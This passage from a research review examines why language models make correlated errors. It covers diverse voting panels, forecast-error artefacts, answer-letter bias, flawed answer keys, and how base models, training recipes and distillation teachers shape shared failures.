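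Tieman and Markou then ranked all 501,942 possible panels of five models by the diversity of their writing. Under majority vote, the 200 most diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of similar accuracy, and slightly more correct answers (72.4 against 71.6). When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse panels answered fewer questions and were no more reliable on those they did answer.

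A developer could apply this method to closed models, because it needs only their text. It cannot show whether two models write alike because of their weights, their later training or the way the provider prompts them.

### Forecasts, random seeds and answer letters

Some high correlations come partly from the way researchers measure errors. The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* made forecasting errors that correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every model's error includes the same outcome, which contributes to the correlation whatever the models predict. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. Two who picked probabilities at random, independently of each other, would still have errors that correlated at 0.75 if half of the events happened.

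The figures for these forecasts are therefore not comparable with correlations between right and wrong answers, and they are weak evidence of shared beliefs. Leaving out the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average (0.78 instead of 0.77), but this check does not address the problem. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a better sign of a common flaw.

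Another artefact can make models appear to lack the same knowledge. If several models lack a fact, they should all fail on the questions that need it. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of such questions, first within single models and then across 24 models.

Repeated answers from one model with independent random seeds showed no detectable groups. Groups appeared only when all the questions in a pass used the same seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. With a shared seed, random numbers that favor the letter B on one question also favor it on the others.

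Across the 24 models, the strongest pattern after overall ability was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern mostly followed the letters rather than the questions. It depended heavily on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" 81% of the time. Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements of the options. Little structure remained, and it disappeared when Ali removed one model from each of two closely related pairs (Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, and Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B). Successive releases in one family may well share training data, but Ali did not test why these models failed together. The method would also usually miss a gap that affected only a few questions. In simulations, it found a planted gap covering nine questions at most a quarter of the time.

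A preference for one answer letter can also inflate agreement on wrong answers. Suppose that two models guess "A" 81% of the time and divide the rest evenly among the other letters. On questions where "A" is wrong, they would give the same answer in about 76% of the cases where both are wrong, without sharing any false belief. Kim and colleagues compared their results with random choice among the wrong options, which does not account for such preferences.

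However, letter preferences probably don't explain all of the agreement. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. The researchers then shuffled the answers between questions, which kept each model's letter preferences but broke the link to the question, and agreement fell to 26% or 27%.

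### Faulty answer keys, difficulty and common pretraining text

Faulty answer keys may account for some of the apparent shared errors in that audit. On 134 of 1,500 questions (8.9%), every model that gave a usable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key. These questions are only candidates for correction, because the models may all be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found similar cases among confident errors shared by GPT-4.1 and Claude models, including a question that every model answered with D although the key lists B. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical model of question difficulty to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

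Gorbett and colleagues detected some shared errors without an answer key. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept the two claims in a pair, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims they both accepted were false, and this check could prove an error rate of at least 11% without the key. It gives only a minimum because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. But it shows that faulty answer keys cannot account for all shared errors.

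The effect of question difficulty is harder to separate out. Tieman and Markou estimated the chance of two models choosing the same wrong answer from how the other 36 models answered each question, so a wrong option that nearly all models choose does not make two particular models look unusually similar. This helps identify close pairs, but it also hides any flaw common to the whole population. If nearly all models had learned the same false fact, their agreement would count as expected.

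There is less evidence about common pretraining text, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* offers a small sign that errors come from it. Across five subject areas, human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' biases. The models may have learned these biases from human writing, but a correlation based on only five points is very uncertain. No study described here compared models that differed only in their pretraining text.

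### Separating the base model from the recipe and the teacher

*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) comes closest to separating the effects of the base model from those of the reinforcement learning recipe. It covers 18 training runs on two small starting models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the R1-distilled Qwen model of the same size. Most of the resulting models were public and came from different groups using different algorithms, and one was trained on spurious rewards. Duan measured how much each run improved performance on mathematics problems that its starting model rarely solved.

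Runs with the same starting model tended to improve on the same problems, consistently enough that a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of about 0.9 with their average gains. Between the two starting models, the average gains correlated at only 0.25. Gains from individual runs were less consistent than the averages. The typical correlation between unrelated runs was 0.50 on the R1-distilled model and 0.33 on the other, so the recipe and chance also affected which problems improved.

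Duan measured gains rather than joint failures, but a model that rarely solves a problem before training and does not improve on it will still usually fail on it afterwards. Runs that start from the same model are therefore likely to leave many of the same problems unsolved, even if their developers chose different algorithms.

The two starting models have the same pretraining, because DeepSeek made the R1-distilled one by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on R1's traces. Later reinforcement learning still improved them on largely different problems, which suggests that distillation can change which weaknesses remain. However, Duan allowed the R1-distilled model about ten times as many tokens per answer, and this may account for some of the difference.

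Two of the 18 runs provide limited evidence about a teacher's effect. Duan trained both by on-policy distillation from another run, JustRL, which had the same starting model. The two students' gains, averaged together, correlated with JustRL's at 0.82, well above the typical 0.50 for unrelated runs on that model. Averaging removes some noise, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the teacher's effect. It also compares the students with their teacher, not with each other.

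*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a particle physics study, better isolates the teacher's effect. It trained networks to classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same network trained without a teacher. Two students with different architectures made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher. Distillation also removed many more mistakes than it added. The result shows that a shared teacher can produce correlated errors, but it doesn't show how strongly R1 has done so, because these networks are far simpler than language models and sort jets into fixed categories.

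Evidence about which stage of training produces shared errors is less direct. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers were already very similar in meaning after supervised fine-tuning, and that preference tuning and RLVR increased the similarity only slightly. If errors follow the same pattern, the base model and fine-tuning data would contribute more to shared errors than the reinforcement learning recipe. But the study did not measure shared errors, and two answers can be similar because both are right.

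No published study appears to isolate the reinforcement learning recipe, the verifier or the teacher as a cause of joint failures among released language models. The large surveys record companies, families and architectures because that information is public, while many developers do not disclose their teachers or verifiers. A fairly simple controlled test of the teacher would be to fine-tune Qwen and Llama models of the same size on traces from R1 and from QwQ-32B, using the same questions, and count how often each pair of models fails together. Researchers could then compare pairs of one Qwen and one Llama student that share a teacher with pairs that do not. To test a verifier, they could keep the base models and training questions fixed and change only the program that determines which answers earn a reward.
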